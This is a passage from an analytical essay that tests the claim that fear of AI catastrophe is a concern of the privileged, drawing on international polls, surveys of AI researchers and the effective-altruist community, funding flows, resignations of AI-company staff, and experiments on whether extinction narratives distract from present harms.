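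A more demanding question is whether people would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. Quinnipiac found in September that 86 percent of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty percent said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll with a majority on the same side. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. None of these questions describes what people would lose by waiting, such as a medicine that arrives ten years late. So they don't measure the trade that Jones and Bostrom describe, and they can't show whether a poorer person would refuse it more readily.

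All of these polls are American, and even Quinnipiac's lowest income band includes many households that are well off by world standards. The polls don't cover the people Arora writes about, such as farmers in India.

### The public and the vocal few

A defender of the charge could reply that it was never about the public, since Crawford wrote about billionaires and Whittaker about Hinton. A poll of 1,397 people probably includes no billionaires, and no survey is needed to show that the executives who signed the 2023 statement are rich.

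This saves the first claim by narrowing it, but makes the second claim, that affluence causes the worry, harder to believe. If a comfortable life led people to fear AI catastrophe, the merely comfortable, such as households on $250,000 or students at Harvard, should show some of that effect, and so far there is little sign of it. If the effect appears only in a few dozen well-known people, the cause is more likely to be something particular to them, such as their work, their friends or what they stand to gain.

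The public may have learned this fear from the elite, since both September polls followed a wave of warnings from the industry. But in the poll where 73 percent were concerned about human survival, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a separate poll in May, CBS News (2026) found that 78 percent thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. People can still take a warning seriously without trusting the person who gives it, particularly when he is warning them about his own product. Even if the public did learn the fear from rich people, rich people would no longer be the only ones who have it.

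The charge holds up best as a claim about priorities. On this view, many people will tell a pollster that AI might kill everyone, but only comfortable people can make it their main concern, because everyone else has to worry about rent. That fits the results from *The Argument* quite well. Testing it would require comparing the incomes of voters who expect extinction and prioritize AI with the incomes of voters who expect extinction but don't prioritize AI. In a poll of 3,008 people, the first group has about 60 members, which is too few to show much about their incomes.

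## Surveys across countries: why richer countries worry more

Worry about AI hardly rises with income within the United States, but several large polls from 2026 found that people in rich Western countries are gloomier about AI than people in most poorer ones. This difference between countries is the strongest survey evidence for the privilege charge.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a survey of 37 countries on 17 September. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports pessimism about jobs and economic inequality, and concerns that are "especially widespread in high-income countries". People in high-income countries were also more likely than people in middle-income ones to expect AI to cut jobs, according to Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*. The United States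 was the third most pessimistic country, with 71 percent expecting fewer jobs, as TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports. (Pew's comparison is between high- and middle-income countries, so it can't show what people in the very poorest ones think.)

Gallup and Microsoft released their own 37-country poll the following week, the first part of a study that will cover 140 countries. In 34 of the 37, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta rank near the top for worry. Gallup calls this the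 "Paradox of the Worried West" because many people in these countries use AI every day.

*Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found much the same. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and people in Europe and North America were more likely to feel nervous. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. The United States and Canada were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

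The list closely fits Arora's view that pessimism about AI is a privilege. The forgone-benefits version of the charge predicts that people in poor countries will be more hopeful about AI, and they mostly are. It also predicts that they will be more opposed to delay, but that is a separate question, since someone can be hopeful about a new medicine and still want the trials finished first.

The distraction version of the charge fits the survey evidence less well. Losing a job is a present harm, and in Pew's survey people in the richer countries were more likely to expect it. Comfort doesn't seem to make people overlook such harms, at least when whole countries are compared.

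### More hope or less fear?

Many of these questions ask people to weigh hope against fear. For *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI's growing presence in daily life, and more were mainly concerned than mainly excited. Suppose an Indian and a Canadian are equally afraid of AI, but the Indian expects it to double her income and the Canadian expects a slightly better phone. The Indian may well call herself more excited and the Canadian more concerned. Their answers would differ because of what they hope for, so a pollster would be wrong to read them as a difference in fear.

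Ipsos found that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common worldwide, and that many people feel both.

The International Social Survey Programme, a long-running collaboration between research institutions, asked only about worry. It asked people in 29 countries how worried they were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs in the next ten years. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that about 60 percent were worried in the average country. The share was roughly 43 percent in Finland, near the bottom, 68 percent in the United States, and roughly 82 percent in the Philippines, near the top.

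The Philippines is far poorer than Finland. It is also in Southeast Asia, whose countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). So people can live in the most hopeful part of the world and still be extremely worried about their jobs. (The country has a large call-centre industry, which may be part of the reason.)

This need not contradict Pew's finding that people in richer countries are more likely to expect job losses, because expecting something is different from worrying about it. A Finn who loses her job can count on unemployment benefits and retraining, so she might reasonably expect AI to destroy a lot of jobs without worrying much about it. If that is the explanation, comfort reduces people's worry about present harms without making them less aware of those harms.

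The Social Survey Programme is a weak test of how rich and poor countries differ, though. Of its 29 countries, only India, the Philippines and South Africa aren't rich by the World Bank's standards. The interviews also took place between late 2022 and early 2026, so some people answered when ChatGPT was new and others after three years of news coverage about it.

Bautista and colleagues also estimated that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in people's attitudes across three questions, about jobs, driverless cars and surgery by robots. The rest is variation among people in the same country.

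Only 6 percent of the variation in worry is between countries, even though the national figures run from 43 to 82 percent, because many people disagree with their neighbours even in a country where 60 percent worry. On the usual statistical assumptions, a 6 percent share means that about two-thirds of countries have between 49 and 70 percent of people worried. These differences are noticeable, but nationality is still a poor guide to what a person thinks.

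Differences in national wealth could therefore explain at most 5 to 7 percent of the variation in these attitudes, and would explain that much only if countries differed in no other way that mattered. The share might be larger in a sample with more poor countries. Income could also explain some of the variation within countries, which this calculation doesn't measure.

### Rich countries and rich people

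Concluding from these polls that rich people worry more than poor people would be the ecological fallacy, and an invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose half the people in each of two countries are poorer and half are richer, by that country's standards, and these are the shares who worry about AI:

| | Poorer half | Richer half | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 60% | 50% | 55% |
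| Poor country | 40% | 30% | 35% |

In this example, worry is 20 percentage points more common in the rich country, but within each country it is 10 points less common in the richer half than in the poorer half. If everybody in the rich country has more money than anybody in the poor one, the shares who worry, from the poorest group to the richest, are 40, 30, 60 and 50 percent. Worry falls as income rises, except at the border between the two countries, where it jumps. Someone who plotted only the two national averages would miss the declines within each country and conclude that money makes people worry.

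A pattern across states or countries can be the reverse of the pattern among individuals. In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less likely to be able to read than people born in the country. This happened because immigrants tended to settle in states where the locals were well educated.

The polls on AI look rather like the invented example. Pew's 2026 survey found more concern in high-income countries, but Digital Watch's *Most people more worried than excited about AI* reports that less-educated people tended to be more concerned in Pew's 2025 survey. Less-educated people usually have lower incomes too. Richer people also seem to get more out of AI. In the Ipsos survey, 70 percent of workers with higher incomes said it had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 54 percent of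 those in low-income households. In the American polls, the richest households were the most hopeful about AI in their daily lives.

A defender of the charge can reply that privilege here means living in a rich country, whatever one's income. Arora uses the word in roughly this sense. Comparing countries is then the right test and involves no fallacy. But this definition also makes an American dishwasher privileged, along with most of the low-wage workers on whose behalf Whittaker objected to Hinton's priorities. Crawford and Whittaker could then no longer use the charge to contrast comfortable Americans with struggling ones, which was their purpose in making it.

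### Is it the wealth?

Even when the charge is about whole countries, it requires wealth to cause the worry, and South Korea is a serious problem for that claim. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 19 percent of Indians (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). The most concerned countries were the United States and Italy, at around half, yet South Korea is about as rich as Italy. Japan is another awkward case, because in the Social Survey Programme's data both Japanese and South Korean people were consistently more comfortable than average with driverless cars and robotic surgery.

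Most rich countries in these polls are Western, so it's hard to tell whether their wealth or something else about them produces the worry. The rich countries of East Asia are among the few cases that can separate the two, and they suggest it is something else. Diego-Rosell described the worry as a "uniquely Western phenomenon", although people in Egypt and Palestine also report negative feelings about AI.

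Expected economic growth is a plausible explanation. GZERO reports that optimists in developing countries often expect AI to drive growth and widen access to opportunities. If people in poor countries are hopeful because they think they have more to gain, that would support the forgone-benefits version. Expected growth might also explain South Korea, where many people have seen technology make their country rich within one lifetime. It explains the most worried countries less well. Italy's economy has barely grown in a generation and America's has grown a lot, but their people were about equally concerned.

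Age is another possible explanation. Pew found that young adults are more enthusiastic about AI and older people more concerned, and poor countries tend to have younger populations. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 30 percent of younger adults and 45 percent of older ones in every country are mainly concerned. Then 36 percent of adults would be concerned in a country where 60 percent are young, and about 41 percent in a country where 25 percent are young. That gap is about five points, while the gap between India and the United States was about thirty, so age would need to have a much larger effect than this to account for most of the difference. South Korea also counts against the age explanation, because its population is older than America's.

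The age pattern also makes it harder to extend Inglehart's theory of secure upbringings from the environment to AI. In most countries younger people grew up richer than their parents did, so under this theory they should worry more.

Trust in government may matter more than either. Stanford HAI reports that Southeast Asian countries, which are the most optimistic about AI, also have the most trust in their own governments to regulate it, while North America and Europe are more sceptical. People plausibly worry less about a dangerous technology when they think someone competent is in charge of it. But the influence could run the other way, because people who see little danger in AI have little reason to doubt that their government can handle it. Both attitudes could also come from general confidence in the country's direction.

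News coverage may also explain why people in richer countries worry more. Tangermann reports in *Désabusé et Méfiant* that in Pew's 2025 survey, about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14 percent in India and 12 percent in Kenya. People can't worry much about something they have barely heard of. Gault points out that company insiders have spent months telling Americans that AI could end all life on Earth. Coverage can also change much faster than national wealth. Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* found that in 17 of the 28 countries it surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people had become less likely to think AI brings more benefits than drawbacks.

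A critic could fairly say that reading about AI is partly a luxury. But if the coverage is accurate, people with that luxury are better informed, and polls can't establish whether it is accurate. Coverage also can't fully explain the differences in concern, because the Japanese have heard as much about AI as the Germans, and young people are both more aware of AI and more enthusiastic about it than their elders.

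AI use is the most puzzling of these explanations. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that 27.5 percent of the working-age population in developed countries used AI in early 2026, against 15.4 percent in developing countries. Diego-Rosell told Gault that Gallup sees a very strong relationship between frequent use, greater trust and lower worry, though he doesn't know which causes which. The pattern is the same as for income in the table. People who use AI a lot tend to worry less, yet several countries where many people use it worry more, so something else about those countries must be pushing worry up.

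Diego-Rosell suggests that where people already feel a lot of stress, some of it may spill over into how they feel about AI. His suggestion covers all three countries where negative feelings dominate, and he adds that Gallup's data can't separate feelings about AI from feelings about everything else. In Palestine, where comfort isn't the explanation, there may be a more direct one. Gault notes that Israel has used AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza, so at least some Palestinians may fear something that has already happened to people they know.

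### Who answers the poll

Part of the gap between countries may come from how pollsters find people. Ipsos conducts its international surveys mostly online. Nearly everybody in a rich country is online, but in a poor country the people who answer online surveys are usually more urban, better educated and richer than the rest of the population. If a pollster reached only the richer half of the poor country in the table, it would report that 30 percent worry instead of 35, and the gap between the two countries would appear to be 25 points instead of 20.

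Because richer people worry less, this error would make poor countries look more hopeful than they are. But it can't explain the whole pattern, since Pew and Gallup do many of their interviews in poorer countries face to face or by telephone and get similar results.

Survey questions about AI may not mean the same thing everywhere. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that awareness and use of AI vary so much that a question that is clear in one country could be confusing in another. If one person knows AI as a chatbot that helps with homework and another knows it as the software that rejected her loan application, they are judging different things when they say whether they feel positive or negative about "AI".

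With 37 countries, these explanations would be hard to separate even if every poll were perfect. Wealth, age, news coverage, use of AI and slow growth tend to occur together, and only a few countries, such as South Korea, have some of these without the others. Gallup's full study of 140 countries should help, particularly if researchers compare people with different incomes within each country before comparing countries.

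### Fear of losing control

Almost all of these results are about jobs, feelings toward AI or its effect on society. A Canadian who thinks AI will make society worse may be thinking of unemployment, fake videos or her children's schoolwork, so her answer is weak evidence of whether she fears a catastrophe.

In Public First's poll, the most relevant of these surveys, loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Seven of the 15 countries were emerging economies, including Nigeria, India and Indonesia. GZERO's report doesn't break this fear down by country, so it doesn't show whether Nigerians share it with Canadians. Still, the overall result makes it unlikely that only a small circle of wealthy people has this fear.

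Just over a third of Public First's respondents also ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. That is a much larger share than in the American poll by *The Argument*, probably because Public First's respondents could name more than two concerns and were asked about the next five years.

"Loss of control" can also mean something much milder than catastrophe. EY's *AI Sentiment Index Australia and New Zealand* (2026) reports that concern about loss of control is higher in those two rich countries than in other markets, but EY connects this concern with people's willingness to let AI make decisions for them. Someone who doesn't want software to choose her insurance could easily share the concern without having any view on human extinction, so the finding may not support the charge.

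The distraction version of the charge is about how people rank catastrophe against present harms. Finding that rich countries are more worried doesn't test this, because they could be more worried about everything. A test has to compare a person's fear of catastrophe with the same person's fear of, say, losing a job. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the public's top concerns are misinformation, job losses and data privacy, and fewer people worry about risks to human civilisation. Talk of extinction may have distracted the public from present harms, but those harms still top the list. To test the charge, a pollster would need to ask for the same ranking in Lagos and Toronto and compare richer and poorer people within each city.

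## Who the people warning of catastrophe are, and what they stand to gain

The polls narrow the privilege charge to its original targets, the people who warn about AI catastrophe in public, fund the warnings, or work on the problem for a living. Many of them came through two overlapping communities, effective altruism and LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Both communities survey their members, but the surveys provide much more information about who the members are than about how much money they have.

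### The organised community

The effective altruists' 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. Sixty-nine percent were men, 75 percent were white, and the median age was 31. Of those who named a university they had attended, almost 30 percent named one in the world's top 25. London and the San Francisco Bay Area are the main hubs, and *EA Survey 2024* reports a growing share of respondents in Washington, perhaps because more of them now work on policy.

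LessWrong's 2023 survey had 558 respondents. About 89 percent of those who gave their sex at birth were male. Seventy-nine percent of respondents were white, and four people were Black. Half of the respondents lived in the United States, and more than half worked in or studied computing. Twelve described themselves as independently wealthy and 45 as unemployed.

So Crawford was roughly right about "white men", but "affluent" is harder to check. The effective altruists' 2024 survey doesn't seem to have asked about income. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares the American public with readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with the same crowd. Its author distrusts the income comparison because the national data seem to include nobody earning over $200,000. Famous universities and computing jobs tend to lead to high pay, so members probably earn more than other people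 their age, although about a quarter of respondents in each community were students.

If the distraction version of the charge is right, these people should ignore the poor. Global health and poverty dominated early surveys of effective altruists, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. For each major cause listed in 2024, at least half of respondents thought it should get significant resources. For 15 percent, the main career plan was "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. A critic could fairly answer that funding malaria nets is not the same as working on biased hiring systems.

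Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors described the culture of the AI safety community in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They argue that web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions hold it together, and that its moral convictions and its claims to knowledge reinforce each other. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites the article for the claim that AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate ones that affect some people more than others. If Ahmed and her co-authors are right, the members' warnings are not independent of one another. But the same is true of many other experts' judgments, because most academic fields also have their own journals, prizes and career ladders.

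### AI researchers are at least as privileged

The privilege of people who worry about AI catastrophe is evidence for the charge only if similar people who don't worry are less privileged. AI researchers are a good comparison. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 people who had recently posted papers on AI. Of these, 81 percent were men, a higher share than among effective altruists, and 71 percent had doctorates. The table shows some of their answers when asked what one thing about AI worried them most.

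| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the last figure as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets in the media and in policy. But the answers are spread over about 50 categories, so by the same standard hardly anyone worries about bias or inequality either. The researchers also put closely related worries, such as alignment, advanced AI, safety and human disempowerment, in separate categories. One answer could fall into up to three categories, so the share who gave any answer of this kind is between 4 and 12 percent.

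That is still a small minority, and these researchers are more cheerful about AI than the public. Only 9 percent thought its risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28 percent of people in a British survey from 2023. If privilege made people fear AI, we would expect the opposite. (Fewer than 8 percent of the people invited took part, and people who build AI have an obvious reason to like it.)

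The comparison becomes more uneven when it includes wealthy optimists. Andreessen is a billionaire, and most people who answer LessWrong's survey presumably are not. He is also richer than Yudkowsky, so greater wealth can't explain why Yudkowsky is the more worried of the two.

### What goes with a high estimate

The best-known estimates by researchers of the risk of extinction come from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The audience at Soares's Harvard talk gave an average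 answer of about 50 percent beforehand, so people who attend talks about AI catastrophe are far from typical of the field.

A median of 5 percent is compatible with O'Donovan's low figure, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist.

Critics dispute the 2023 survey. AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 people to take it, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates researchers' concern. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have made people underrate its methods.

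It would help to know whether estimates differ by country, employer or seniority, but the published evidence on this is thin:

- **Country.** O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences on major issues between researchers in Britain and the rest. Seventeen percent of their sample worked in low- and middle-income countries, but they don't report whether this group feared extinction more or less. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, Asian researchers expected AI to outperform humans at every task in about 30 years and North Americans in about 74. That is a large gap, but it concerns timing and not danger.
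- **Employer.** Researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to think the public worries too much about AI. They also worried more about hype (7 percent against 4) and jobs (9 against 7), and less about the environment. O'Donovan and colleagues report no such gap on existential risk.
- **Seniority.** In the 2016 survey, seniority did not predict when researchers expected human-level AI. Neither O'Donovan and colleagues nor Kestin and Soares give extinction estimates by rank.

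Researchers' beliefs about the technology seem to matter more. In O'Donovan's survey, 5 percent of those who thought human-level AI was inevitable worried most about extinction or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't. The first group was also more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible, so the same belief seems to increase both alarm about AI and impatience for it.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Learning those ideas may make people worry, or only worried people may bother to learn them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts thought a deadly AI catastrophe was about five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Both findings can be explained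 without differences in wealth, although neither survey seems to have tested whether wealth matters.

Researchers may also be growing more cautious. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in O'Donovan's 2024 data, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent supported it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

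### A wider coalition

The description "young white men with good degrees" no longer fits the people who sign the warnings. Hinton and Bengio signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban. So did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Prince Harry; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump in May 2025 about machines that nobody could control. Many of these people are privileged, but they have little else in common, and few of them are longtermists.

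Senator Bernie Sanders fits the charge least well, because he has spent his career attacking billionaires on behalf of workers. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. Sanders also shows that someone can campaign against present and future harms at once.

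Sanders was worried because "the very people building this technology" admit the danger, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). His support therefore adds no independent evidence of the danger, and if the engineers are mistaken, so is he. The same may be true of many bishops, princes and senators who sign statements about a technology they don't work on.

National security specialists have more expertise of their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* describes a survey of 111 of them. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent thought the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe had already reached the level they would set as a limit on pushing for American leadership in AI. But the survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that organised the superintelligence statement,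 so even this evidence is linked to the organised community.

Governments outside the West have acknowledged catastrophic risk on paper since at least November 2023. China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), joined Bengio and others in Beijing to call for limits on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. Abungu, in Kenya, argues that countries of the Global South should care about highly capable AI, and Caesar Atuire, the Ghanaian philosopher who wrote with Jecker, wants existential risk on the agenda alongside other harms.

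Other experts from lower-income countries reject the framing. Gebru, who was born in Ethiopia, considers it a way to evade accountability, and Arora considers Western pessimism a luxury. Britain called the international summit it hosted in 2023 the AI Safety Summit, while India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. Nobody seems to have a good count of how many experts hold each view, even in the two leading AI powers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts as a first step, and predicts many contradictory answers.

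These examples count against the idea that only Westerners worry about catastrophe. They are weaker evidence about class, since Yao and Atuire are professors and not poor by the standards of their own countries. Neither a Nairobi lawyer who fears losing control of AI nor Whittaker speaks for low-paid workers in their own country.

### Who pays for the warnings

The charge is most accurate about the funders. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to AlgorithmWatch's position paper by Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That probably makes it the field's largest donor, though most of its giving has gone to other causes, such as global health. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded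 Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is another major donor.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Both then owned part of a company that builds AI while paying for research on its dangers. Anthropic's founders said they wanted a safer company at the frontier, and Tallinn and Moskovitz may have wanted the same. Whatever their motives, both investors stood to make a great deal of money if AI went well.

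Money like this also pays for influence. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp point to a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example doesn't show that the money changed Heinrich's mind.

Hundreds of people now have careers that depend on such grants, and a researcher funded to prevent extinction has a financial reason not to conclude that extinction is unlikely. That motive could raise the rate of false alarms. But anyone who can do technical safety research can usually earn far more at an AI company, where the incentive is to find the products safe enough to release. So greed is a poor explanation for why a safety researcher chooses grant-funded work, though it may help explain why she doesn't change her mind once she is there.

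When the 2026 campaign began, more political money was going to opponents of strict AI regulation than to supporters of safeguards. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who oppose strict regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. If funding from interested parties is a reason to distrust the warnings, it is a somewhat stronger reason to distrust the reassurance, which received more of it. Anthropic also has an interest in its gift, because its rivals would have to follow the same rules.

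### People who warn and profit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fits the self-interest version of the charge better than anyone at a charity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of doom as 10 to 25 percent. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune. Sceptics have long suspected that talk of extinction is a sales pitch, because it implies that the product is very powerful.

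The same list gives Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent. Hinton no longer works for an AI company, and his number is nearly the same as Amodei's. If Amodei made his up to sell shares, it is a strange coincidence that he picked roughly what a retired professor believes. (He might have picked it because Hinton believes it, of course.)

In July 2026 Amodei was one of 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Other signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI which automates AI research could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress. They also said each company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

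The statement's signatories may be stuck in a race that none of them can safely leave, in which case sincere people would ask an outsider to slow everyone down. Or they may have found an easy way to look responsible, since the statement asks for tools but doesn't commit any company to using them. Slowing the whole frontier could also help whoever is ahead by making it harder for others to catch up, but that doesn't explain why people at companies that are behind would sign.

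Supporting a slowdown is easy for someone who doesn't expect it to happen. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace at the 2026 World Economic Forum but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that by September one expert thought slowing the race could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties. OpenAI's decision in August to pause training a model is better evidence of sincere concern than any of these statements, because the company probably lost time and money by pausing.

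### People who quit

Some people have warned at their own expense. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he was 75 and had sold the company a start-up ten years earlier, so he had less to lose than most of his colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he believed he would lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later backed down, and he kept the shares.

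Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been there for four months and would have received his first shares after six. Coxon said that by leaving early he gave up any reason to talk up Anthropic's value. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, counts nine other researchers who have resigned with warnings about AI. Mills notes that many of the earlier ones left after years of work, so they had presumably received their shares.

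Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, where he used to work. His post may have made him richer if warnings of extinction are good marketing, but if they scare off investors or bring in regulation, it lowered the value of his shares on top of whatever else he gave up. Critics can't easily claim both that such warnings are good marketing and that Coxon made a real sacrifice, though they may reasonably be unsure which is true. He also gained attention, since more than 100 million people saw his post.

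Several insiders agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, said Coxon was right and that the company has no plan yet. Hubinger considers today's models low-risk but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, also backed Coxon (Common Dreams quotes both men). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. All of them come from the same small field, so they aren't independent witnesses either.

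Coxon gave up money, which is good evidence that he was sincere and makes it hard to argue that he was only selling something. But sincere people can be wrong. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that October. Coxon has better evidence than Miller had, since he worked on the systems he fears, but people should be persuaded by that evidence rather than by his resignation. By his own account, he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared that competition would eventually make it do so. Outsiders can judge that argument without knowing what he gave up.

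Giving up a fortune doesn't free people from the outlook of their class either. They may still have spent their adult lives among well-paid engineers, with an engineer's sense of which problems are interesting. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and expects AI to make nearly every human permanently unemployable. Lin said that people should be angry with him and everyone else who develops AI, but he wasn't worried about facing them. "We live in a bubble," he said. "I won't meet those people."

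Whittaker had to make this point with a line she invented for Hinton. Lin said something close to it himself, and his statement supports her complaint better than her imitation did. He has noticed the harm to other people and thinks their anger is justified, but he doesn't expect the harm to reach him. Whether he is right about the jobs is a separate question.

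## Experiments on what changes people's worry about AI

Surveys can show who worries about AI, but the distraction version of the charge is a claim about cause and effect. Researchers can test it by randomly choosing who hears about a future catastrophe, then asking everyone about present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

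The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | February 2024 (US) | May 2024 (US and UK) | June 2024 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
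| They are likely within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be large (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some will look true by chance. After they corrected for this, only the +0.18 was clearly different from zero, and it was in the opposite direction to what the critics claim.

The 0.42-point drop is the critics' strongest evidence. It just missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance after the correction, and it is somewhat plausible psychologically, because a biased hiring system may seem less important to someone who has just read about extinction. But the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. The two estimates average to a drop of roughly 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

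But reading five headlines in one afternoon is a weak substitute for years of news coverage. The experiments predate the warnings of 2026. The article also gives no results by income, so it can't show whether well-off readers are easier to distract than poor ones.

### Is there only so much worry to go round?

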